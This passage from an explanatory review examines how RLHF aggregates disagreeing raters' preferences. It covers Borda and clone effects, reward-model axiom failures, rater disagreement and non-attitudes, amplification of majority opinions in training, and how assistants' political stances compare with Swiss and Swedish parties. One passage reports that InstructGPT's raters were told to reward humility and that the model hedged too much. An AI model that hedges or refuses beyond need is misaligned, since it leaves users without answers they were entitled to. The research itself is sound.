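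Near-duplicates are a likely source of such shifts. Developers usually use a language model to generate the answers for raters, and it may produce the same point in many slightly different wordings. Suppose we add six rewordings of DDD, the bundle that supports all three policies, to the example with 13 raters. RRR, which opposes all three, then overtakes RDD as the top answer, with a Borda score of 0.552 against 0.547. The extra copies help RRR more because it beats DDD by eight to five, while RDD beats DDD by only seven to six.

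*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard reward fitting is vulnerable to this problem and demonstrates it with the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance got the highest average reward at first, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-duplicates. When the researchers gave less weight to answers that closely resembled others, adding the near-duplicates hardly changed the average rewards. The raters were simulated and the set of answers was artificially divided, and the researchers draw no conclusion about how common the problem is in real training data.

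### When the model overrules everyone

If all raters prefer one answer to another, the preferred answer always has the higher Borda score. This may not hold for the scores from a real reward model, because the model can't set each score independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, can rank an answer above one that every rater prefers.

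For example, in a version of their construction with two features, answers differ in how firmly they support compulsory voting and how clearly they are written. Answer A is firm and clear, B is less firm but equally clear, and C is neutral and unclear. Most raters care a great deal about clarity and slightly favour compulsory voting, so they rank A above B above C. The others want only as little support for compulsory voting as possible, so they rank C above B above A.

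Each pair of answers splits the raters in the same proportions, so the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly. A and B differ by one unit of firmness, while B and C differ by one unit of firmness and one of clarity, so the two gaps can be equal only if the model gives clarity no weight. We can then add near-copies of the three answers, including a version of C that is slightly clearer and slightly less favourable to compulsion. Every rater prefers this version to C, the majority for its clarity and the minority for its stance. But the model still rewards firmness and gives clarity almost no weight, so it ranks the original C higher.

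Ge and colleagues show that any linear method based only on which answer the majority prefers can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extend the result to more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. They also prove that linear models respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions of difference between answers evenly and the differences are equally large. Developers can influence which comparisons they collect, but real data is unlikely to be that regular.

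These proofs show that failures are possible. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured them in data from a deliberation experiment in which people in groups of five each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. A linear model fitted with the standard loss reversed 2.2 percent of the unanimous preferences and 22.7 percent of the other majority preferences. A linear model on the same features, fitted with a method designed to avoid reversals, reversed only 0.4 and 1.7 percent, respectively. So most of the failures came from the standard loss, not the linear form. The models used fixed text features, whereas developers often train the whole network. A large pool of raters would also agree unanimously much less often than a group of five.

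### How strongly raters feel

Comparisons also leave out how strongly each rater prefers an answer. Suppose sixty raters would gain 1 unit of satisfaction from answer A over answer B, and forty would lose 5. Choosing A would lower the group's total satisfaction by 140 units. If the sixty would instead gain 5 units each and the forty would lose 1, choosing A would raise the total by 260. Raters who pick the answer they prefer would split sixty–forty in both cases.

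Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of answers from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They imagine an assistant that helps students with college admissions. Most users come from wealthier families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little but may greatly harm poorer students. Standard training does rank answers by their average value in some cases, such as when disagreement adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving extra weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

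Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tried to measure how strongly raters preferred one answer to another by asking how much they would pay to replace one with the other. They collected more than 25,000 judgments, which took about 6 to 10 percent longer than ordinary comparisons. The amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than the Bradley–Terry formula implies. When the researchers trained one model on the amounts and another on simple choices, the first predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56 percent less error. No money changed hands, so the amounts are only what raters said they would pay.

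Whitfill and Slocum are mainly concerned with trade-offs between questions, which arise even when only one person's preferences count. Correcting dangerous medical advice counts the same in a comparison as fixing a spelling mistake. In one of their DPO runs, the loss fell overall but rose on 27 percent of the prompts they tracked. Training that improves an assistant's answers to some questions could likewise make its stance on a contested question worse by the raters' own standards. Simple choices between answers don't contain the information needed to judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

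## How much do raters disagree, and do they hold the views they report?

Two raters who compare the same pair of answers typically agree on which is better about two thirds to three quarters of the time, compared with about half if they guessed. Most of these figures come from everyday tasks such as writing and summarising, so we can't learn much from them about disagreement on contested questions.

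In an early experiment described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers picking the best of four texts agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. They agreed with the raters they had hired on only 38 percent of choices in one task and 46 percent in another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports 73 percent agreement among the raters who supplied the training data. OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers, but a second group that did not take the selection test agreed slightly more often, at 77 percent. Anthropic let raters decide for themselves what was helpful, and its researchers agreed with them only about 63 percent of the time, according to *Training a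 Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

Average agreement of 73 percent could arise in very different ways. Every pair of answers might split a large pool of raters 84 to 16, or the pool might be unanimous on 46 percent of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. Telling these apart requires several people to judge the same pair, but most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater.

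Two newer datasets do have several raters per pair. MultiPref has four for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, counted a pair as split if raters favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that measure, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs were split. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had a rater who strongly preferred it. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports a much higher 85 percent, but it counts any difference on a five-point scale as disagreement, even between a 4 and a 5.

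### Conversations about values

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models and collected their judgments on questions that divide people. They asked each participant to hold two conversations on any topic, two related to their values, and two about something controversial in their own community. Abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict came up often in the controversial conversations. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

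Before the conversations, most participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. They disagreed widely about whether it mattered that a model aligned with their values, with an average score of 54 out of 100. People who asked the same thing also rated answers differently. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked some version of "Does God exist?" In the US sample, the most popular model was the favourite in only 45 percent of the groups of four in which it appeared.

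PRISM's ratings don't isolate participants' opinions. Longer answers scored higher, while refusals and answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" scored lower. But features like these explained only about 6 percent of the variation in scores, so both values and taste could still account for much of it. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same set of answers.

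Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), fills part of that gap. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts. The researchers also surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries, asking them to choose between answers selected to express different values. Some answers leaned towards religion and tradition, some towards secular reasoning, and some were balanced. People's choices varied widely within every country, and their average scores clustered around the middle. A middling score is ambiguous, as it was for the political centrists in the first section, because someone who always picks the balanced answer gets the same score as someone who picks the traditional answer half the time and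 the secular one the other half.

Raters must choose from the answers on the screen, which limits them more when those answers are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues generated sets of four answers in the usual way, by sampling repeatedly from one model. On average across models, only 15 percent of the sets included an answer that leaned traditional. Asking the model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised the share to 60 percent.

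### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read small samples of split pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and identified why the raters disagreed. A disagreement could have several causes, so the shares for each cause add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
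| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusals (range across four types) | 4–20% | 0–4% |

The list has no category for values. Contested topics appear mainly in disagreements about refusals, such as whether a model should help design a video game about overthrowing the US government. In another case, a user asked why Latinos are "privileged", and raters disagreed about which of two answers had better resisted the premise. Some conflicts of values may be hidden in other categories, but most of the disagreement in these datasets is about how to answer an ordinary request. The data contains so few political disagreements between raters that they may have little effect on an assistant's stance on compulsory voting.

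Zhang, Wang and colleagues then tested whether reward models score answers differently when raters are split. They trained models on each dataset and compared the scores of the two answers in 500 new pairs. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, scored the answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed and 1.22 points apart when they were split. The gap was 1.34 when raters had strong preferences on both sides and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie. So the model favoured one answer almost as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

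Training on every rater's choice, rather than only the majority's, did not solve the problem. A sixty–forty split should in theory produce a small gap in reward, but a reward model has to predict from the text alone whether a new pair of answers will divide people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues got better results from a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so disagreement among raters follows some pattern. The AI judges that developers often use to evaluate assistants have a similar fault. They consistently picked a winner even when people were split, which penalised assistants for asking users to clarify an unclear request.

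### Choices without settled opinions

One way to check whether raters hold the views they report is to ask them again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days. They favoured the same answer 68 percent of the time, and only 59 percent of the time if their first preference had been slight. Different raters agree with each other about as often. The sample is tiny and the tasks differ, but some of the apparent disagreement between people may come from people changing their minds.

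Survey researchers have studied such instability since Converse's 1964 work, and they call an answer that reflects no actual opinion a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that survey results can change sharply when "I don't know" is an option. Non-attitudes don't predict what people do and are inconsistent with the same people's answers to related questions.

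A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A rater who reads about compulsory voting might think of civic duty one day and of fines for poor people the next. Both concerns are sincere, so either choice carries some information about the rater's values, but neither reflects a settled view.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests for a genuine preference. A rater should respond similarly when the same item is repeated later, when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, when the answers appear in a different order, and when other items involve the same value. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 57 percent of these as non-attitudes and 32 percent as constructed preferences. One participant gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?"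 scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model.

Most of the inconsistent ratings on value-laden topics turned out to be constructed preferences rather than non-attitudes. However, Ghafouri and colleagues define non-attitudes partly as responses to material that offers no plausible basis for a preference. An answer about abortion could hardly meet that definition, even if the rater had never thought about the subject. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often raters have no opinion on a contested question.

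In *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset used to test the effect of wording, 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI. When two requests meant the same thing, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

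These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. Excluding inconsistent raters might also remove people who sincerely hold more permissive views, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether it would improve reward models. They found that raters' backgrounds hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, but PluriHarms found that traits such as education, in combination with the content of a request, help explain why people disagree. So at least some disagreement between raters is systematic, even though individual raters are inconsistent.

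People may also fail to recognise their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 raters to pick the better of two answers and then justify the choice. On some trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it. Raters missed 91 percent of 200 such swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. They may still have had a preference when they chose, since they could no longer see the two answers side by side and some gave reasons that fitted their original pick. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed a third to a half of the swaps, so opinions on contested questions may be somewhat firmer.

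Developers could easily miss unreliable choices in their data. When Wu reversed a random 10 percent of the labels in Anthropic's dataset, the reward model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

A pooled stance may therefore lack holders even among the raters who produced it. Suppose only twenty of the sixty raters who picked the answer for compulsory voting would still defend it a month later. The stance would still pass the strict test for being held, but its apparent majority would not exist.

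### Preferred or merely acceptable

A rater with a firm opinion may still accept more than one answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three AI answers as acceptable or not, instead of choosing a favourite. The prompts came from themes in Malaysian online debate, such as whether private companies should use Malay and how to show solidarity with Gaza at work. Three participants judged the answers to each of 107 prompts, and in 70 percent of these judgments the participant accepted more than one answer.

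Chua and colleagues emphasise that 79 percent of prompts had at least two answers that a majority accepted. Participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two such answers. The result is therefore good evidence that these participants were tolerant, but not that they agreed on particular answers. The sample of 20 people is also too small for a national estimate.

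If a rater would accept either answer, a forced choice still records a win for one and a loss for the other. Training then pushes the assistant away from an answer the rater would have accepted. A compromise that nobody holds may also be acceptable to nearly everyone, but comparing two answers can't show that.

Preferring an answer also doesn't mean agreeing with it. A supporter of compulsory voting may still want an assistant to stay neutral on the issue. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. It also told them to reward humility, and its researchers suspected that this was why the model hedged too much. They acknowledged that the model was partly aligned to their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions. Some of an assistant's caution may therefore reflect its designers' policy, which the raters were only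 following.

### Who the raters are

The early rater pools were small. About 20 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk supplied roughly 80 percent of the data at one stage of Anthropic's 2022 project. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey about their background, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent were Bangladeshi, and 17 percent were American. Three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly 90 percent had a degree. In a similar survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the raters were more likely than InstructGPT's to be White and American.

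Later projects recruited more widely, but gaps remain. PRISM has census-matched samples only for the United States and Britain. Its participants are all English-speaking online workers, and they skew White, Western and educated. Two thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English, but the dataset covers only five countries. Meta balanced a subset of 2,215 raters by age, gender and ethnicity.

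How much the choice of raters matters probably depends on the task. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of raters they were trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6 percent. The difference is small, but all the raters came from the same contractor pool and mostly judged everyday requests. In PRISM, which focuses on values and controversy, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone. When all 100 were American men, the rest of the US sample tended to get a model they liked less than when the 100 came from the whole sample.

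## What happens when a model is trained on a known mix of opinions?

A company's rating data rarely shows what its raters think about an issue such as compulsory voting, so it's hard to tell whether the finished assistant's stance matches theirs. Researchers can instead choose the opinions in the training data themselves. If 60 percent of the examples take one side and 40 percent take the other, the model might learn to give a compromise, to give the majority view every time, or to give it on about 60 percent of questions. In the experiments so far, compromises are rare, and models usually give the majority view more often than its share of the training data, but not every time.

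### The main experiment

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans. They kept questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divide college graduates from people with a high school education or less, and 104 that divide evangelical Protestants from everyone else.

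The researchers trained the model on half of the questions in each set, each in 25 wordings, and held back the other half to see whether a lean would spread to new questions. For each pair of groups they built eleven training sets, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

They trained three small base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. Training always began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers. Some runs stopped there, and others continued with direct preference optimization (DPO), group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both in either order. In GRPO, the model answers each question eight times, and training favours the attempts that match a target answer. The last stage used the uneven mix, and any earlier stage used a balanced one.

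Suppose a model trained on 60 percent Democratic answers gives the Democrats' most common answer to 72 of the 100 party questions it trained on and the Republicans' to the other 28. Its agreement score is 72 / (72 + 28), or 0.72. The amplification score is the agreement score minus the Democratic share of the training data, here 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, or 12 points. It is negative if the agreement score is lower than that share. The calculation ignores answers that match neither group, so a model with 36 Democratic answers, 14 Republican ones and 50 others would also have an agreement score of 0.72.

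### Small majorities grow

Llama scored 0.72 on this mix after SFT alone, 0.70 when GRPO followed SFT, 0.75 when DPO followed SFT, and 0.77 with GRPO and then DPO.

The table averages amplification over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixes that contain both groups' answers. A model that matched the mix exactly would score 0 points, and one that always gave the larger group's answer would score 25.

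| Training path | Average amplification (points) | Range across models and pairs of groups |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 |

Every path exaggerated the imbalance on average, as did 44 of the 45 combinations of path, model and pair of groups. Part of the effect comes from the agreement score, which counts only the model's most probable answer, so a model that gives one option a 60 percent chance counts as fully choosing it. When Liu and colleagues compared full distributions of answers instead, the exaggeration shrank, especially after SFT alone, but did not disappear. It also persisted when they mixed the opinions with five times as many general-knowledge questions.

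The two paths that ended in GRPO exaggerated least, probably because GRPO learns from differences among the model's own attempts. If all eight attempts pick the same option, they earn nearly the same reward and the model learns little. DPO makes a model very confident, so the model may learn almost nothing from a later GRPO stage. Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025), in *Value Drifts*, also found that different preference-training methods produced different values from the same preference data, so an assistant's stance can depend on an engineering decision unrelated to what raters think.

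Most of the exaggeration disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their answers then stayed close to the training mix, so 60 percent Democratic examples led to roughly 60 percent Democratic answers. The models still leaned towards whichever group supplied more of the examples.

The lean also spread, more weakly, to the questions held back from training. Some of this spread may have come from the models learning to prefer higher or lower option numbers rather than particular opinions, because the effect of the training mix usually reversed when Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order.

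Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, avoided this problem by averaging over both orders. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism, and trained models towards one side only. After a short period of supervised fine-tuning, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions, including ones about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. The models also favoured that side when they answered in their own words.

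In both experiments, the models had only two answers per question to learn from. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) instead used the full spread of survey answers from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa in *No Preference Left Behind*. During DPO, the models increasingly favoured the most common answers over the alternatives, and the alternatives over the rarest answers. The two models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, are far weaker than current assistants.

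### Compromises were rare

Some OpinionQA questions offer up to five options, so a model could give a middle answer. If one group's most common answer is "very harmful" and the other's is "somewhat helpful", a model might answer "somewhat harmful". On questions covered in training, at most 2.5 percent of answers matched neither group in 43 of the 45 combinations, and 5.2 and 8.5 percent did in the other two. On new questions, 7.7 to 18.9 percent matched neither group. Some of these answers may be more extreme than either group's, so these figures could overstate the number of compromises.

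The design made compromises unlikely, however, because every training example favoured one group's answer or the other's. Raters who compare a wider range of answers may well favour a compromise, as in Shirali and colleagues' calculation for the survey about electric vehicles. But a modest change in how often each answer appeared in those comparisons was enough to rank a different answer first.

### What a balanced score can hide

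Liu and colleagues treat an agreement score of 0.5 as equal alignment with both groups, and they consider it desirable for a model not to systematically prefer either. But very different models can score 0.5. One might pick each party's answer half the time on every question. Another might always answer 50 questions as most Democrats would and the other 50 as most Republicans would. The second model has a fixed set of stances that perhaps few people, if any, hold.

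Some of the balanced models seemed to have fixed bundles of opinions. Liu and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0, when a model gives every option equal probability, to 1, when it gives one option all the probability. After training on a balanced mix, average confidence was below 0.25 with SFT alone but above 0.9 with DPO followed by GRPO. On a question with two options, 0.9 corresponds to giving one of them a probability of about 99 percent. The models trained with DPO and GRPO therefore strongly favored one side on most questions, and their opinions were balanced only when added up across questions.

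Chance may have decided which side the models took. In the SFT and DPO stages, each question had 25 training examples, so even a balanced training set had to favour one party by at least 13 to 12 on every question.

Reducing amplification can also make a model's combination of answers more politically mixed. The models that reasoned first were almost certain of each answer, so an agreement score of 0.6 means they answered about 60 percent of the questions like most Democrats and 40 percent like most Republicans. A model that exaggerated the same mix to 1.0 would always give the Democrats' most common answer. The reasoning model's overall score is closer to the mix of opinions in its training data, but it may be harder to find a real person who shares its combination of answers.

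We can't settle whether anyone holds a given mix of the two parties' answers by looking at all the questions together. There are about 10^29 ways to divide 100 questions evenly between two parties, so nearly all of the resulting sets of answers must be held by no one. But a fully partisan set may be held by no one either. If 60 percent of Democrats gave the most common answer to each of ten questions, and their answers to different questions were unrelated, only 0.6 percent would give it to all ten. Real answers are related, so the true share would be higher, but there may still be no Democrat who gives the most common Democratic answer to all 100 questions.

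Mixed views are not necessarily unusual. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites Converse's 1964 argument that most people's political beliefs are only loosely connected, and that mainly the politically engaged have more tightly connected beliefs. A better test would take a few related questions and count how many survey respondents gave the same combination of answers as the model.

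Liu and colleagues' experiment can't provide that count, because they trained the models on each group's most common answers and not on individuals' full sets of answers. The models could learn what each group tends to say about a question, but the data didn't show which answers the same person gave across questions. The most common answer can also be a poor summary of a group. On many of the questions, Democrats and Republicans had similar spreads of opinion and differed only in which answer was most common.

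Other researchers have studied this gap in models that simulate survey respondents. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tests separately whether a model matches the totals for each question and whether it matches how answers go together. A model can get every total right and still combine the answers wrongly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* reports a 2026 finding that neither fine-tuning a model nor asking it to play a particular kind of person reproduced the links between answers in the World Values Survey. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), training on whole questionnaires captured these links better than training on one question at a time, but usually matched the totals for each question less well.

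Training data without any politics can still produce unexpected combinations of political views. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models trained only on opinions about sports teams supported gun rights more than the original model did, and also supported abortion. Many Americans hold both views, but nobody chose that combination for the models. The models may have only learned to state opinions, since the original usually denied having any and the trained models contradicted themselves more often.

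### Undoing a learned lean

Developers who discover a political lean in a model may try to remove it with more training. Liu and colleagues tested this with eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning could bring any of them to 0.5, using a training set that was 40 to 60 percent Democratic.

DPO preserved much more of the original lean, and a balanced training set hardly changed it. A model first trained only on Republican answers needed about 70 percent Democratic examples to reach the middle. With GRPO, the same model still gave mostly Republican answers even when every new example was Democratic, perhaps because it produced too few Democratic answers for training to reward.

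DPO followed by GRPO exaggerated the training mix least, but it also made an existing lean hardest to remove. On that path, no mix could produce equal agreement in 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the 11 Qwen versions, or 8 of the 11 OLMo versions. An assistant's stance could therefore persist even if a developer later recruits a more balanced pool of raters.

As one-sided training continued, Dierking and colleagues' models also became less able to answer from the opposing side when told to. In most of these failures, they could no longer recognise which answer fitted that side. A little extra training on recognising the answers raised success from near zero to over 90 percent, and the models largely kept their default lean towards the side they were trained on.

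Models can also pick up a lean from other models. Liu and colleagues took pairs of models that leaned towards opposite groups, had them answer questions about general knowledge, common sense and arithmetic, and trained smaller models on the answers. On the questions from the opinion training, smaller models whose teachers leaned opposite ways differed in their agreement scores by 1.5 to 5.6 points on average. The teachers differed by about 63 points, so only a small part of the lean carried over, but it did so even though the smaller models' training data contained no opinion questions.

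### When people supply the ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* collected ratings of AI answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The researchers used DPO to train separate models on different groups' ratings, and an AI judge scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was about the same.

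People within these groups often disagreed. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. A model trained on women's ratings therefore doesn't express a view that women in general share.

The way the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect on toxicity than the raters' gender did:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
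|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The last result may partly reflect a lack of data, because only about 260 of the 1,761 answers had unanimous ratings. But the amount of data can't explain everything, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Averaging may help because it preserves some of a lone rater's objection. If two raters give an answer 2 out of 5 for toxicity and a third gives it 5, the majority rating is 2 but the average is 3.

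These results concern tone, not positions on contested questions, and keeping every rating still produced a single model for everyone, which may suit no group well. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters in three equal groups, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model fitted to everyone's choices between pairs of answers predicted new choices with 46.9 percent accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. It was right 56 percent of the time for one group and about 40 percent for the other two. Separate reward models for different kinds of preference reached 67.9 percent overall. The simulation covered only style and didn't train an assistant.

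## Do today's assistants share the views of any real group?

On most single questions, many real people share an assistant's stance, and those people tend to be left of centre. It is much less clear whether anyone shares an assistant's whole set of answers, because researchers have nearly always compared models with group averages, not individuals.

### Early models and American opinion

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* introduced OpinionQA, the question set that Liu and colleagues later used for training. In 2023 the paper tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on its 1,498 questions and compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of Americans who had chosen it.

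Their measure accounts for how far apart the options are. It takes the average number of steps we would have to move a model's answers to match the public's, divides this by the largest possible number of steps, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and the public splits evenly between the first two. A model that always picks the first option is half a step away on average, out of a possible three, so it scores 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. A model that always picks the last option scores 0.17.

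All 60 demographic groups in the data were closer in opinion to the general public than any of the models were. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

Some of the gap came from excessive certainty. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model trained with human feedback, typically assigned more than 99 percent of the probability to a single option. Its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99 percent, which made the majority view among Democrats look nearly unanimous. Real people still held that view, since millions of Americans approved of Biden. Any individual American would also score badly on this measure, because it compares one person's single answer with the range of answers the public gives.

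### Swiss politicians and Swiss referendums

More recent evidence comes from Switzerland, where politicians publish their answers to a detailed questionnaire called Smartvote. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put 67 of its policy questions to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. The options were yes, rather yes, rather no and no.

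On a map based on the politicians' answers, all 66 models fell in one small region left of centre. The nearest parties were the Green Liberals and the centrist Die Mitte. Chinese and Western models did not differ detectably, nor did open and closed ones.

The models also agreed with one another more than politicians from the same party did, averaging 92.3 percent agreement against 88.6 percent. Barmettler calculated agreement from squared differences between answers, scoring yes as 100, no as 0, and the milder answers as 75 and 25, so these percentages are not shares of identical answers. They correspond to typical gaps of about 28 and 34 points, which means the models were only somewhat more alike than party colleagues.

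Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, using the official summaries. Gemini refused nearly every question in the main test, which left eight models. On Smartvote, these eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats.

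The models may have moved towards the centre because they became more reluctant to approve changes, which left-wing parties more often support. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Some real voters also reject proposals from both sides, like those in Los Angeles County who opposed every proposition.

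GPT-5.4's answers matched the Swiss majority in 47 of 48 votes, including 12 of the 13 closest. It could have learned many of those results from news reports in its training data, and Barmettler calls this the most serious doubt about the finding. Models did not do significantly worse on referendums held after their release, but that check has little statistical power, because even Llama 4 Maverick and Command A, both released in early 2025, had only eight later votes each. GPT-5.4 is newer, so few if any of the 48 votes can have come after its release. It also gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh 98 percent of the time, as we would expect if it had memorized the outcomes.

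Even a genuine match with the electorate would not mean that any Swiss voter shared all of GPT-5.4's views. Each referendum had its own majority, so possibly no voter gave all 48 winning answers, just as no voter in Los Angeles gave all 28 winning answers there.

### Swedish essays and parliamentary motions

People more often ask an assistant to write something than to vote. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues asked six models for opinion pieces, policy briefs, social media posts and other texts on 107 political issues (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). They generated 148,302 texts and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which side each one took. They had not yet finished checking its judgments against those of human readers.

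When the prompt did not specify a side, GPT mostly wrote balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, while Grok mostly gave only the case in favour on 50. The researchers knew the positions of all eight parliamentary parties on 97 issues, and they measured each model's average distance from each party on a scale from −2 (completely disagree) to 2 (completely agree). The table shows three of the models.

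| Party | Claude | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Green Party | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, though sometimes by less than a hundredth of a point. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model.

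We can't infer shared views from these distances. The parties' positions are all 1 or 2 points from the middle of the scale, so a model that always wrote perfectly balanced texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. It would be closest to whichever party most often took mild positions. GPT's results may largely reflect this effect.

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method in the United States and found that models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on a subset of issues. The Swedish models had no comparable party preference.

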